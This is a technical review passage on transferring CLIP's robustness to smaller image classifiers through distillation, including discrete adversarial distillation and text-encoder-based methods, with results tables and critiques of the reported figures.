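For natural shift, CLIP can serve as a teacher without adversarial fine-tuning, because the original model already classifies sketches, paintings and odd photographs well. The most detailed attempt to transfer this robustness is by Zhou et al. (NeurIPS 2023), who use a frozen CLIP ViT-L/14 as the teacher and ordinary ImageNet classifiers as the students. In the main experiments, all training images are ImageNet images or altered copies of them.

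A student could gain a lot of robustness from the CLIP teacher, which is much more accurate under natural shift than a standard classifier with the same ImageNet accuracy. Zhou and colleagues report that the teacher scores 87.7% on ImageNet-R, 61.6% on ImageNet-Sketch and 64.2% on ImageNet-A. A ViT-B/16 trained on ImageNet with AugReg, a strong recipe of standard augmentations, matches the teacher's 79.9% on ImageNet but scores only 39.5%, 29.2% and 19.0% on the other three datasets.

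Some of the teacher's scores differ from those published elsewhere, though. *EVA-CLIP* (Sun, Fang and colleagues, 2023), a paper on training larger CLIP models, lists OpenAI's ViT-L/14 at 75.5% on ImageNet and 70.8% on ImageNet-A. Zhou and colleagues report a score 4.4 points higher on ImageNet and 6.6 points lower on ImageNet-A, without explanation. This doesn't affect the students' scores, but it makes the remaining gap to the teacher uncertain.

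### What plain distillation achieves

The simplest experiment uses the standard distillation loss on ordinary ImageNet images, with equal weight on the label and the teacher and a temperature of 4. Each cell below gives a student's accuracy in percent, first without CLIP as teacher and then with it.

| Student | ImageNet | V2 | R | Sketch | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 79.9 → 78.6 | 67.9 → 67.2 | 39.5 → 51.5 | 29.2 → 34.7 | 19.0 → 16.0 |
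| ViT-S | 77.8 → 79.3 | 66.0 → 68.8 | 36.9 → 45.9 | 25.3 → 30.6 | 11.9 → 18.1 |
| ResNet-50 | 76.1 → 77.8 | 63.2 → 67.6 | 36.1 → 47.0 | 24.1 → 32.3 | 0.0 → 7.4 |
| ResNet-34 | 66.5 → 74.5 | 54.7 → 63.2 | 32.4 → 41.2 | 21.0 → 28.5 | 3.0 → 3.6 |

All four students gain 9 to 12 points on ImageNet-R, even though the teacher labels only ordinary training images. Zhou and colleagues call this surprising. CLIP's soft labels for photographs must contain information that helps the students classify drawings, perhaps about which classes are similar in shape.

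Part of the distilled ResNet-34's gain on other test sets is not effective robustness in the sense of Taori and colleagues, because its accuracy on standard ImageNet also rose by eight points. A standard ResNet-50 is a fairer comparison because its ImageNet accuracy is similar. The distilled ResNet-34 beats it by five points on ImageNet-R and ties with it on ImageNet-V2. The baseline ResNet-34, at 66.5%, also looks undertrained, because every teacher that Zhou and colleagues tried with this loss, including a ResNet-50, raised its accuracy by about six points or more.

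Plain distillation may need many images to work this well. Zhou and colleagues had all of ImageNet, but *Distilling from Vision-Language Models for Improved OOD Generalization in Vision Tasks* reports that with limited labelled data, plain distillation improved a student on familiar images without passing on the teacher's ability to handle unfamiliar ones.

### How DAD makes harder images

Zhou and colleagues then add images that are difficult for the teacher. Their method, discrete adversarial distillation (DAD), adapts discrete adversarial training (DAT). *Enhance the Visual Representation via Discrete Adversarial Training* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2022) introduced DAT for training a classifier without a teacher.

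Both methods rely on VQGAN, an image model from *Taming Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (2020). VQGAN compresses an image into a grid of entries from a fixed codebook and then rebuilds the image from them. An encoder first produces a vector $v_{ij}$ for each cell of the grid. The model swaps each vector for the nearest codebook entry $z_k$, and a decoder turns the grid of entries back into pixels:

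$$Q(x) = \mathrm{Dec}\big(q(\mathrm{Enc}(x))\big), \qquad q(v)_{ij} = \underset{z_k}{\arg\min}\,\|v_{ij} - z_k\|$$

DAD encodes each 8-by-8 block of pixels as one of 16,384 codebook entries. A 224-by-224 image becomes 784 indices of 14 bits each, or about 1.4 kilobytes, compared with 150 kilobytes of raw pixels. The codebook cannot represent faint pixel noise, so an adversarial perturbation either disappears in the reconstruction or changes some of the indices and appears as a difference in texture or shape.

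The discrete adversarial images look more natural than ordinary adversarial examples. Mao and colleagues measured an FID, a standard distance between sets of generated and real images, of 14.65 for their discrete adversarial images and 65.18 for images attacked in pixel space.

DAD makes and uses its images in five steps:

1. Compute the gradient of CLIP's classification loss for an ImageNet image $x$ with label $y$.
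2. Add 0.1 times this gradient to the image, in a single step, to get $x + \delta$.
3. Pass the result through VQGAN, which gives $x' = Q(x + \delta)$.
4. Keep $x'$ only if CLIP still assigns it to the correct class, and store it.
5. Train the student to match CLIP on both $x$ and $x'$.

Mao and colleagues put no limit on the attack's perturbation radius because VQGAN's output looks like a plausible image anyway. Computing the exact gradient would require backpropagating through VQGAN, which would more than triple the memory and compute. They therefore take the gradient at the reconstruction $Q(x)$ and apply it to $x$, on the grounds that the two images are nearly the same.

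The full objective adds one term to ordinary distillation:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DAD}} = (1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{CE}\big(y, S(x)\big) + \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}_t\big(T(x)\,\|\,S(x)\big) + \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}_t\big(T(x')\,\|\,S(x')\big)$$

$\mathrm{KL}_t$ is the divergence at temperature $t$, and Zhou and colleagues again set $\alpha = 0.5$ and $t = 4$. Unlike ARD and RSLAD, DAD attacks the teacher instead of the student and uses the teacher's output on the altered image in the last term. Step 4 removes the images that fool the teacher, which would otherwise produce misleading targets.

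### Results on ViT-B/16 and ResNet-50

Zhou and colleagues also trained a ViT-B/16 on the DAD images with hard labels only. This separates the effect of the images from the effect of CLIP's soft labels, though CLIP still made and filtered the images.

| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | V2 | R | Sketch | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 79.9 | 67.9 | 39.5 | 29.2 | 19.0 |
| Plain distillation | 78.6 | 67.2 | 51.5 | 34.7 | 16.0 |
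| DAD images, hard labels | 80.2 | 69.8 | 51.7 | 36.9 | 24.6 |
| DAD | 79.6 | 69.9 | 65.1 | 46.1 | 31.8 |
| DAT | 81.5 | 70.8 | 47.3 | 34.8 | 30.2 |
| CLIP teacher | 79.9 | 72.9 | 87.7 | 61.6 | 64.2 |

On ImageNet-R, the soft labels alone add 12.0 points, the images alone add 12.2, and the two together add 25.6, so the effects are roughly additive. On ImageNet-A, plain distillation lowers accuracy by three points and the images alone raise it by under six, but DAD, which combines the two, raises it by nearly 13. CLIP's soft labels seem to help on ImageNet-A only when paired with the harder images.

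The DAD student has almost the same ordinary accuracy as the undistilled model, so nearly all of these gains count as effective robustness. The student closes about half of the gap to the teacher on ImageNet-R and Sketch and just over a quarter on ImageNet-A. On ImageNet-V2, it gains only two points and remains behind DAT.

A ResNet-50 student also improves, reaching 51.6% on ImageNet-R, 35.8% on Sketch and 7.7% on ImageNet-A, compared with 42.0%, 27.3% and 4.4% for DAT with the same architecture. The undistilled ResNet-50 scores 0% on ImageNet-A by construction.

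Students do better still if they first train on a broader dataset. Zhou and colleagues applied DAD to a ViT-B/16 pretrained on ImageNet-21K, which has about 14 million images, and it reached 72.1% on ImageNet-R, 51.2% on Sketch and 40.3% on ImageNet-A. DAT with the same pretraining scored lower on all three, at 55.2%, 41.7% and 36.7%, but higher on ordinary ImageNet, at 83.1% against DAD's 79.8%.

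Combining the two methods was less successful. Adding a hard-label loss on the student's own adversarial images gave the best ordinary accuracy of any ViT-B/16 trained on ImageNet alone, 81.9%, but ImageNet-R fell from 65.1% to 53.2%. The extra term seems to pull the student away from the teacher, and it removes about half of the gain. (Zhou and colleagues report single figures without a spread over repeated runs, so differences of a point or less mean little here.)

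### Where should the teacher look?

The previous sections left open whether a student should match the teacher's output on the clean image or on the altered one. Zhou and colleagues provide some evidence on this. They also ran ARD and RSLAD, which both use the clean target $T(x)$, with CLIP as the teacher and DAD's images as the altered ones.

| Loss | ImageNet | R | Sketch | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
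| ARD | 80.1 | 55.6 | 38.6 | 27.3 |
| RSLAD | 79.9 | 55.9 | 39.8 | 25.5 |
| DAD | 79.6 | 65.1 | 46.1 | 31.8 |

ARD trails DAD by 9.5 points on ImageNet-R and beats hard labels on the same images by only four. Besides using a different target, ARD lacks DAD's separate term for matching the teacher on clean images. RSLAD has such a term and does no better than ARD. The choice of target is therefore the most likely explanation for DAD's lead, although RSLAD also differs from DAD in having no hard label.

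*Knowledge distillation* (2021) describes distillation as matching two functions, and recommends giving both models the same view of each image. This view of distillation suggests a plausible reason for the difference. If a distortion makes a cat look somewhat like a fox, the target from the clean image still has the original confidence in "cat". The teacher's output on the distorted image shows how its prediction changes, which is useful to the student even when no label fits the image well. If the goal is to handle unfamiliar images, CLIP's predictions on altered images are presumably the ones to copy.

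This doesn't contradict Goldblum and colleagues, who found the clean target better in ARD. They attacked the student in pixel space to make it adversarially robust, and they had no filter to remove images that fooled the teacher.

### Do the gradients matter?

DAD's images differ from the originals because of both the attack on CLIP and the pass through VQGAN. Zhou and colleagues tested the effect of the attack by removing it. With VQGAN reconstructions of unperturbed images, ViT-B/16 scored 49.3% on ImageNet-R, 34.9% on Sketch and 24.0% on ImageNet-A, while ordinary accuracy rose to 80.9%. They conclude that the attack's gradients are needed to find diverse images. However, they overstate the difference by reporting DAD's average over five test sets as 69.5%. Its five scores average 58.5%, so DAD leads the version without gradients by 6.7 points, not 17.7.

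It is also unclear what this experiment isolates, because the description omits whether the student still learned from CLIP's soft labels. If it did, the gradients added almost 16 points on ImageNet-R. If it did not, the right comparison is with DAD's images and hard labels, which gave 51.7%, and the gradients added little more than two points.

*Discrete Representations Strengthen Vision Transformer Robustness* (2021) trained a ViT directly on VQGAN's codebook entries, without an attack or a teacher. Accuracy rose from 38.2% to 48.8% on ImageNet-R and from 28.6% to 39.1% on ImageNet-Sketch, but fell from 16.9% to 14.8% on ImageNet-A. Discarding fine texture apparently helps a classifier recognise drawings, so part of DAD's gain on drawings may come from VQGAN rather than CLIP. DAD's gain on ImageNet-A is harder to explain this way.

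A second ablation replaced VQGAN with Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model. The student then scored 45.9% on ImageNet-R, 33.4% on Sketch and 22.0% on ImageNet-A. The ImageNet-R score is lower than that of plain distillation, which uses no generated images. But the prompt was always "A photo of an object", which contains no information about the class, so this is a poor test of what diffusion models can contribute. Zhou and colleagues suggest that a better prompt might help.

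### Training cost

Since the attack targets a frozen teacher, its images never go out of date. DAD attacks each image once and reuses the result, whereas adversarial training needs a new attack at every update. Zhou and colleagues estimate the cost of training a ResNet-50 for 100 epochs as a multiple of ordinary training:

| Method | Attack steps | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0 | 1x |
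| DAD | 1 | 2x |
| DAT | 1 | 3.5x |
| Adversarial training | 10 | 11x |

The 2x figure covers the compute for training on twice as many images and seems to leave out the teacher. Making the altered images takes only one attack per image, which adds little compute when spread over 100 epochs. Running CLIP during training could add much more, because its image encoder has 304 million parameters and has to process every new random crop if the teacher and student are to get the same view. Storing CLIP's outputs avoids this only if the crops are fixed in advance.

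### Smaller students lose ordinary accuracy

Zhou and colleagues write that DAD is especially effective for smaller models. This is true compared with data augmentation methods such as DAT, but not compared with plain distillation from the same teacher. The next table shows how many points each student gains or loses when DAD replaces plain distillation.

| Student | ImageNet | V2 | R | Sketch | A |
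|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | +1.0 | +2.7 | +13.6 | +11.4 | +15.8 |
| ViT-S | −5.5 | −4.8 | +7.0 | +5.2 | −0.1 |
| ResNet-50 | −2.1 | −2.6 | +4.6 | +3.5 | +0.3 |
| ResNet-34 | −10.9 | −9.5 | +4.8 | +0.6 | +0.9 |

Only ViT-B/16 improves on every set. The ResNet-34 reaches 74.5% accuracy on ordinary ImageNet with plain distillation but 63.6% with DAD, which is lower than with no teacher. With DAD it gains about five points on ImageNet-R and almost nothing on Sketch or ImageNet-A, which for most uses doesn't make up for the lost ImageNet accuracy.

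Zhou and colleagues attribute the loss to small networks lacking the capacity to fit both ordinary images and CLIP's behaviour on altered ones. This is probably right, though the training schedule may also contribute. *Knowledge distillation* reports that a ResNet-50 matched a much larger teacher under heavy augmentation, but only after very long training. Longer runs might also narrow the gap for DAD's smaller students.

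### Corruptions and attacks

DAD mostly transfers CLIP's strengths, and CLIP is not especially good at classifying corrupted images. The usual measure on ImageNet-C is mean corruption error, an error rate scaled against a reference network's, so lower is better. The CLIP teacher scores 60.2, worse than the 54.5 of an ordinary ViT-B/16. A student trained by plain distillation also does worse than that ViT, at 61.5. DAD lowers the student's error to 53.2, a small improvement on ordinary training, but DAT reaches 44.7.

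The ResNet-50 starts from a much worse score of 76.7, so it has more to learn from CLIP. Plain distillation improves the score to 69.0 and DAD improves it to 67.4, both better than DAT's 74.2. Whether a CLIP teacher helps with corruptions therefore depends on how well the student does without one.

No such dependence shows up under a strong attack. Zhou and colleagues ran AutoAttack on ordinary, DAT and DAD versions of a ResNet-50 and a ViT-B/16, and all six models scored 0.0%. Under weaker attacks, DAD improved the ResNet-50's score from 23.5% to 43.5% (a single-step attack) and from 1.0% to 12.6% (PGD). The ViT-B/16's score under PGD hardly changed, going from 24.7% to 25.0%. A score of 24.7% for an undefended model suggests that the PGD attack was weak.

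The method was unlikely to produce adversarial robustness, because before an image reaches the student, VQGAN removes the precise pixel pattern that an attacker exploits. But Mao and colleagues report some improvement for DAT under AutoAttack, perhaps with a smaller perturbation radius.

### Does the theory favour a foundation model?

Zhou and colleagues support the method with a series of lemmas. They start from the reasonable premise that a model's error on a test distribution $P'$ is at most its error on the training distribution $P$ plus a term that grows with the Wasserstein distance $w(P, P')$. This distance measures how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other. Training images closer to the test images therefore give a better guarantee. A further lemma treats training on adversarial images as ordinary training on a nearby distribution.

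The last lemma is meant to bring in the foundation model. Let $\mathcal{P}_1$ be the set of distributions that the foundation model trained on and $\mathcal{P}_2$ the set that the student trained on. Let $D_1$ and $D_2$ be the distributions of adversarial images made with each model. Then, averaging over test distributions $P'$,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[w(D_1, P') - w(D_2, P')\big] \;\le\; 2\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sup_{P \in \mathcal{P}_1} w(P, P') + \sup_{P \in \mathcal{P}_2} w(P, P')\Big]$$

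The foundation model's images lie closer to the test distribution only if the left side is negative. The lemma does not establish this, because it only bounds the left side above by a sum of distances, which is never negative. If the two terms on the right average 3 and 2, for example, the bound is 10, and the lemma holds whether the foundation model's images are nine units closer to the test images than the student's or nine units further away.

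The right side is also symmetric in the two models, so the same argument applies to the claim that the student's images are closer. A more varied $\mathcal{P}_1$ can only raise the first term, which loosens the bound. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge part of this when they write that a more diverse training set may lead to greater variation in performance. They then infer that it makes a robust student more likely, which does not follow.

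The case for a foundation model therefore has to rest on the experiments, and the results for the altered images alone are mixed. Training on images altered using CLIP, with hard labels, can be compared with DAT, which alters images using the student's own gradients. CLIP's images give better results on ImageNet-R (51.7% against 47.3%) and Sketch (36.9% against 34.8%), but worse results on ImageNet-A (24.6% against 30.2%), ImageNet-C and ordinary ImageNet. If CLIP's images were generally closer to unfamiliar test images, they should have given better results on ImageNet-A too.

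Zhou and colleagues also estimated Wasserstein distances from the internal statistics of a ResNet-50 and found that DAD does comparatively well on test sets far from ordinary ImageNet. This agrees with their prediction that a broadly trained teacher helps most when the test images differ most from the training images. This analysis does not measure how far DAD's own images are from those test sets.

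### Work since 2023

No one seems to have independently replicated DAD, which matters because its largest gains come from one set of runs. Later papers bear on its two main ideas, that CLIP can pass on robustness through ImageNet images and that generated images help.

The strongest competitor to DAD's ViT-B/16 is a student of the same size that starts from CLIP's weights. Sun and colleagues list OpenAI's CLIP ViT-B/16 at 77.7% on ImageNet-R, 48.2% on Sketch and 50.0% on ImageNet-A. These are all higher than the scores of DAD's student, although the CLIP model's ordinary accuracy is only 68.3%. *Simple yet Effective Semi-supervised Knowledge Distillation from Vision-Language Models via Dual-Head Optimization* (2025) distilled a CLIP ViT-L/14 into a CLIP ViT-B/16, using labels for 1% of ImageNet.

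| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | V2 | R | Sketch | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, zero-shot | 66.7 | 60.8 | 74.0 | 46.2 | 47.0 |
| The same model after distillation | 78.7 | 70.1 | 70.9 | 48.0 | 41.1 |
| DAD student | 79.6 | 69.9 | 65.1 | 46.1 | 31.8 |

The distilled CLIP model scores a point lower than DAD's student on ordinary ImageNet and higher on every other benchmark. Starting from CLIP looks like the better choice for anyone who can run a ViT-B/16. DAD is more relevant to architectures with no pretrained CLIP version, but these tend to be the small ones, where DAD loses the most accuracy on ordinary ImageNet.

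The same table shows that distillation on ImageNet can also reduce robustness. This student gained 12 points on ordinary ImageNet but lost about three on ImageNet-R and six on ImageNet-A. The odd scores of Zhou and colleagues' teacher follow a similar pattern. Its accuracy is higher on ordinary ImageNet and lower on ImageNet-A than Sun and colleagues report. Some tuning on ImageNet might explain this, though Zhou and colleagues describe the model as frozen and pretrained.

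Popp, Laube and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Knowledge Distillation Under Unknown Covariate Shift Through Confidence-Guided Data Augmentation*, examined more directly why plain distillation falls short. They removed whole groups of images from the training set and tested the student on them. In one experiment, the task was to tell men from women in celebrity photographs, and the 500 training images showed only young blond women and older men who were not blond. Worst-group accuracy was 91.9% for the teacher, a CLIP ViT-L/14, and 53.4% for a small ViT-T student. Of the 2,351 test images on which teacher and student disagreed, 96% belonged to groups missing from the training set. The student had matched the teacher where it had data and relied on hair colour or age elsewhere.

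Their remedy, ConfiG, generates images on which the two models disagree. It adjusts the inputs of Stable Diffusion to minimise

$$S(x')_y^2 + \big(1 - T(x')_y\big)^2$$

where the subscript $y$ picks out the probability of the intended class. The first term makes the image hard for the student, and the second keeps the teacher confident, so that the label stays correct. DAD does something different. Its attack lowers the teacher's confidence without reference to the student, and its filter then discards the failures.

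With ConfiG, the student's accuracy on its worst group rose from 53.4% to 88.2%. A simpler step, which edits an image towards the other class before the optimisation begins, gave 87.0% by itself. The full method mattered more in a test on sports photographs taken in unfamiliar places, where accuracy rose from 37.7% to 44.1% with the editing step alone and to 58.7% with the full method. The teacher scored 95.7%. A standard set of automatic augmentations, with no generated images, did better than ConfiG on this test, at 61.7%, and combining the two gave 69.8%.

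These results are a good reason to choose images according to what the student gets wrong, and show that diffusion models can be more useful than Zhou and colleagues' ablation suggested. But the training sets had at most a few hundred images per class, and Popp and colleagues compared ConfiG with six diffusion-based methods, not with DAD, so it is unclear whether ConfiG would beat DAD on all of ImageNet.

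Other recent work changes the distillation target instead of the images. *CLIP-RD* (2026) reports gains of 1.1 to 2.0 points on ImageNet variants over an earlier method for distilling CLIP into smaller CLIP models. *BIRD* (2025) transfers robustness from small teachers, without a foundation model, by having the student match the structure of their internal representations.

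## Small students that keep CLIP's text encoder

The students in the previous section could classify images only into the 1,000 ImageNet classes. A student that keeps CLIP's text encoder replaces only the image encoder, so users can still add a new class by encoding its name and storing the resulting vector with those of the other classes. This works only if the student maps images of a class it never trained on close to the right text vector.

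In *Distilling Large Vision-Language Model with Out-of-Distribution Generalizability*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2023) distilled a CLIP ViT-L/14 into a small student, a ResNet-18, on six datasets. They trained the student on some of the classes in each dataset and tested it on the rest.

| Dataset | Training images | Seen classes | Unseen classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaltechBirds | 4,122 | 100 | 100 |
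| StanfordCars | 2,874 | 98 | 98 |
| Flower102 | 3,112 | 51 | 51 |
| Food101 | 35,700 | 51 | 50 |
| SUN397 (scenes) | 38,663 | 200 | 197 |
| tiered-ImageNet | 314,108 | 351 | 97 |

The ResNet-18 started from random weights, so no earlier pretraining could have exposed it to the unseen classes. The teacher's web-scale training data probably included most of these classes, since they contain many similar concepts.

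### Matching the teacher's image space

Let $s(x)$ be the student's vector for an image, $F(x)$ the teacher's, and $w_c$ the text vector for class $c$, all scaled to length one. The simplest loss, $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{cls}}$, is TeCoA's loss without the attack, applied to $s(x)$. It uses the class text but not the teacher's image encoder.

This gave 65.4% accuracy on seen classes but only 12.8% on unseen ones. Adding a loss that trains the student to copy the teacher's image vectors directly, $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{mse}} = \|s(x) - F(x)\|_2^2$, helped a little. However, the student could not copy the vectors accurately. Even when $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{mse}}$ was the only loss, its vectors on Food101 were on average 28 degrees from the teacher's.

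Li and colleagues got further with a contrastive loss, which requires $s(x)$ to be closer to the teacher's vector for the same image than to its vectors for other images $x'$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{im}} = -\log \frac{\exp\big(-\|s(x) - F(x)\|_2^2/\tau\big)}{\sum_{x'}\exp\big(-\|s(x) - F(x')\|_2^2/\tau\big)}$$

(The published formula omits the minus sign and logarithm, presumably by mistake.) With $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{cls}}$ and this loss, the student's Food101 vectors were 69 degrees from the teacher's, yet the student did better on unseen classes than with $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{mse}}$. For example, this can happen if the teacher's vectors for a cheesecake and a pizza point at 0 and 30 degrees. A student vector for the cheesecake at 20 degrees is 20 degrees off but closer to the teacher's pizza vector, while one at −60 degrees is 60 degrees off but still closer to the teacher's cheesecake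 vector.

The last loss, $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{vl}}$, trains the student to match the teacher's estimates of how well each class name fits an image. It is the KL divergence from the teacher's class probabilities to the student's, computed over the teacher's 256 most likely classes and only on images the teacher classifies correctly. Only tiered-ImageNet has more than 256 seen classes, so on the other five datasets this is ordinary distillation restricted to those images.

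The table gives accuracies in percent, averaged over the six datasets. The five-shot figures are accuracies after fine-tuning on five labelled images of each unseen class.

| Training | Seen | Unseen, zero-shot | Unseen, five-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{cls}}$ | 65.4 | 12.8 | 30.3 |
| $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{mse}}$ | 33.2 | 11.0 | 15.1 |
| $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{cls}} + \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{mse}}$ | 67.4 | 15.3 | 35.1 |
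| $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{im}}$ | 48.6 | 21.5 | 28.5 |
| $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{cls}} + \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{im}}$ | 67.3 | 19.8 | 38.7 |
| $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{cls}} + \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{im}} + \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{vl}}$ | 68.7 | 21.7 | 40.5 |
| The same, with richer text | 69.4 | 24.1 | 41.5 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, zero-shot | 76.4 | 79.1 | – |

Most of the improvement on unseen classes comes from $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{im}}$. Using it alone gives better results on unseen classes than combining it with $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{cls}}$, but loses nearly 19 points on seen classes.

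### Richer class descriptions

The second part of the method changes the text. A class name such as "lotus" doesn't describe petals or leaves, so Li and colleagues had ChatGPT write one sentence on the shape and appearance of each class and added it to prompts such as "a photo of a lotus". This spread the class vectors further apart and raised zero-shot accuracy on unseen classes from 21.7% to 23.6%. Captions generated for each training image, used without these descriptions, raised accuracy only to 21.9%, probably because they were too general. For example, one caption for a particular model of Acura mentions only a white car parked in a field.

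Prompting for more detailed descriptions had mixed results, raising accuracy on tiered-ImageNet from 23.5% to 24.2% but lowering it on StanfordCars from 20.0% to 19.0%. In a simulated robot task, the student had to say which of 26 household objects were in a pile. The descriptions raised overall accuracy on unseen objects from 76.3% to 83.0% but lowered the F1 score, which counts missed objects as well as false alarms, from 23.7% to 11.7%. The student had become more likely to overlook unseen objects that were there.

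Li and colleagues also tried replacing the prompt "a photo of a" with eight trainable vectors. These overfitted to the seen classes and cut zero-shot accuracy on unseen classes to 17.2%. But learned prompts adapt quickly, and combining them with the descriptions gave the best five-shot result, 42.5%.

### Why the gap to the teacher is so large

The best student reaches 24.1% on unseen classes, compared with 79.1% for the teacher and about 1% for guessing. The student's small size explains only part of this gap, since CLIP's own ResNet-50 scores 64.1%. When Li and colleagues trained a larger student, a ViT-B/32, from scratch, it memorised the training images and did worse than the ResNet-18. The small number of training images is a more likely cause.

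Work with more data supports this. *CLIP-RD* distilled a CLIP ViT-B/16 on 9.4 million captioned web images. Its ResNet-18 student reached 38.6% zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet and its ResNet-50 student 55.1%, compared with 67.1% for the teacher. These students have their own small text encoders, and the captions almost certainly mention many ImageNet classes, so this is not a strict test of unseen classes.

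Popp, Metzen and Hein (2024), in *Zero-Shot Distillation for Image Encoders*, kept the teacher's text encoder and trained an image encoder with 11 million parameters on about 100 million web images, then on generated images of the target classes. It came within five points of its ViT-B/32 teacher on pets, flowers, cars and dishes. They trained it only to copy the teacher's image vectors, with a loss much like $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{mse}}$, the weakest in the table above. Direct copying may need far more images than Li and colleagues had.

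### Text as a domain-neutral target

The text encoder's other use is to help a student recognize familiar classes in unfamiliar styles. Domain generalization benchmarks are the standard tests of this. PACS, for example, contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same seven classes. A model trains on three of these domains and is tested on the fourth, and the benchmark score is the average over the four choices of test domain.

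Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *A Sentence Speaks a Thousand Images*, reasoned that an image of a dog always has a style, whereas the word "dog" need not. Even "a photo of a dog" suggests a medium, so their method, RISE, averages the text vectors from 80 templates, including "an art of" and "a tattoo of the". The result, $e_y$, is the target for every image of class $y$, whatever its style. RISE adds two losses to the usual label loss and plain distillation from CLIP:

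$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{abs}} = 1 - \cos\big(s(x), e_y\big), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{rel}} = \sum_{d}\Big(\cos\big(s(x), e_{d,y}\big) - \cos\big(e_y, e_{d,y}\big)\Big)^2$$

Here $e_{d,y}$ is the text vector for a class in a particular training domain, such as "a cartoon of a dog". The first loss pulls the image's vector towards the neutral vector. The second requires the image's vector to be as similar to each domain vector as the neutral vector is.

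With a CLIP ViT-B/16 as teacher and an ImageNet-pretrained student, the average accuracies over four benchmarks were:

| Student | Ordinary training | Plain distillation | RISE |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 65.4 | 68.6 | 69.6 |
| ResNet-50 | 69.5 | 72.5 | 73.8 |

The teacher averaged 77.7% after Huang and colleagues fine-tuned it for Terra Incognita, a set of wildlife photographs on which it scored only 34.1% zero-shot. Plain distillation accounts for 3.0 points of the ResNet-50's 4.3-point gain, and the text losses account for the other 1.3.

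On PACS, plain distillation scored 88.4%. Adding $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{abs}}$ raised the score to 89.0% with the averaged text vector, but only to 88.5% with the wording "a photo of a dog", and left it at 88.4% with CLIP's image vectors as the target. Averaging therefore provided nearly all of the gain, though differences this small could be noise.

In *Leveraging Vision-Language Models for Improving Domain Generalization in Image Classification*, Addepalli, Asokan and colleagues (2023) give stronger evidence that text is the more neutral target. They classified images with CLIP by comparing each image with either the class text or the average image vector of the class in the training domains. Across four benchmarks, accuracy was 73.7% with the text and 58.2% with the image averages. Image vectors did better than text only when they came from labelled images in the test domain, which are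 not available in this setting.

The method trains the student towards both the class text and the teacher's image vector. It first trains only a linear layer that maps the student's features into CLIP's space, then freezes that layer and trains the rest of the student. Training both parts at once lowered accuracy on unseen domains from 79.5% to 73.2%, apparently because the student lost useful features from its ImageNet pretraining. The averages below cover five benchmarks.

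| Student | Ordinary training | Plain distillation | Text and image targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 (86 million parameters) | 72.0 | 71.9 | 75.5 |
| ViT-S/16 (22 million) | 68.9 | 69.1 | 71.7 |
| ResNet-50 (26 million) | 66.9 | 66.8 | 68.3 |

Plain distillation gives no improvement here, although it gained three points for Huang and colleagues. One difference is that all of these runs average the model's weights over training. In Huang and colleagues' comparison, weight averaging without a teacher raised a ResNet-50 to 71.9%, close to the 72.5% from plain distillation, so the two may provide much the same benefit.

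It is also unclear which method is better for small students. Addepalli and colleagues reran RISE with a ViT-B/16, and their own method beat it by 1.5 points. But on the four benchmarks that both papers used, their ResNet-50 averages 73.5%, slightly below RISE's published 73.8%.

Anyone who can run a ViT-B/16 would again do better starting from CLIP's weights. *PatchGen* (2026) lists zero-shot CLIP at 70.2% on the five benchmarks and the best fine-tuned version at 79.1%.

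### New classes and new styles are different tests

On PACS, the student trains on the text vector for "dog" and must then map a sketch of a dog to the same vector. On CaltechBirds, the test images are photographs similar to the training ones, but their correct text vectors are new. A student that mapped every image exactly onto the text vector of a training class could be perfect on PACS, but it would lose the detail needed to tell new bird species apart.

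The ablations fit this account. When Addepalli and colleagues used only one target, text gave 75.2% on unseen domains and image vectors gave 70.0%. Li and colleagues found the reverse on unseen classes, with 12.8% for text alone and 21.5% for $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{im}}$ alone. A target that removes style may also remove what distinguishes new classes, though this comparison is only suggestive because the students and losses differ.

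Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) separated the two abilities more cleanly in a controlled experiment, reported in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* They trained small CLIP models from scratch and tested them on sketches of a fixed set of classes. Every model had seen photographs of those classes, and only the other training images varied.

| Images added to the photographs | Accuracy on the test sketches |
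|---|---|
| None | 19.5 |
| Sketches of other classes | 19.2 |
| Other styles, no sketches | 30.1 |
| Other styles, and sketches of other classes | 28.1 |
| Other styles, and sketches of all classes | 44.3 |

Training on sketches of other classes did not help, and it lowered accuracy by two points when the training data also included other styles. Kempf and colleagues suspected that the model had learned to assign every sketch to a class that had sketches in its training data. When they trained instead on sketches of classes that were not among the possible answers, accuracy rose from 19.2% to 27.1%, and from 28.1% to 36.9% with the other styles included. Adding a few sketches to a distillation set could therefore reduce accuracy if they cover only some of the classes that the student must tell apart.

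Varied styles helped in both cases, and web images provide them. *CLIP-RD*'s ResNet-50 is about 20 points less accurate on ordinary ImageNet than DAD's ResNet-50, which was trained on ImageNet images, but it reaches 66.9% on ImageNet-R, compared with 51.6% for DAD's.

### Recent work on unseen domains and classes

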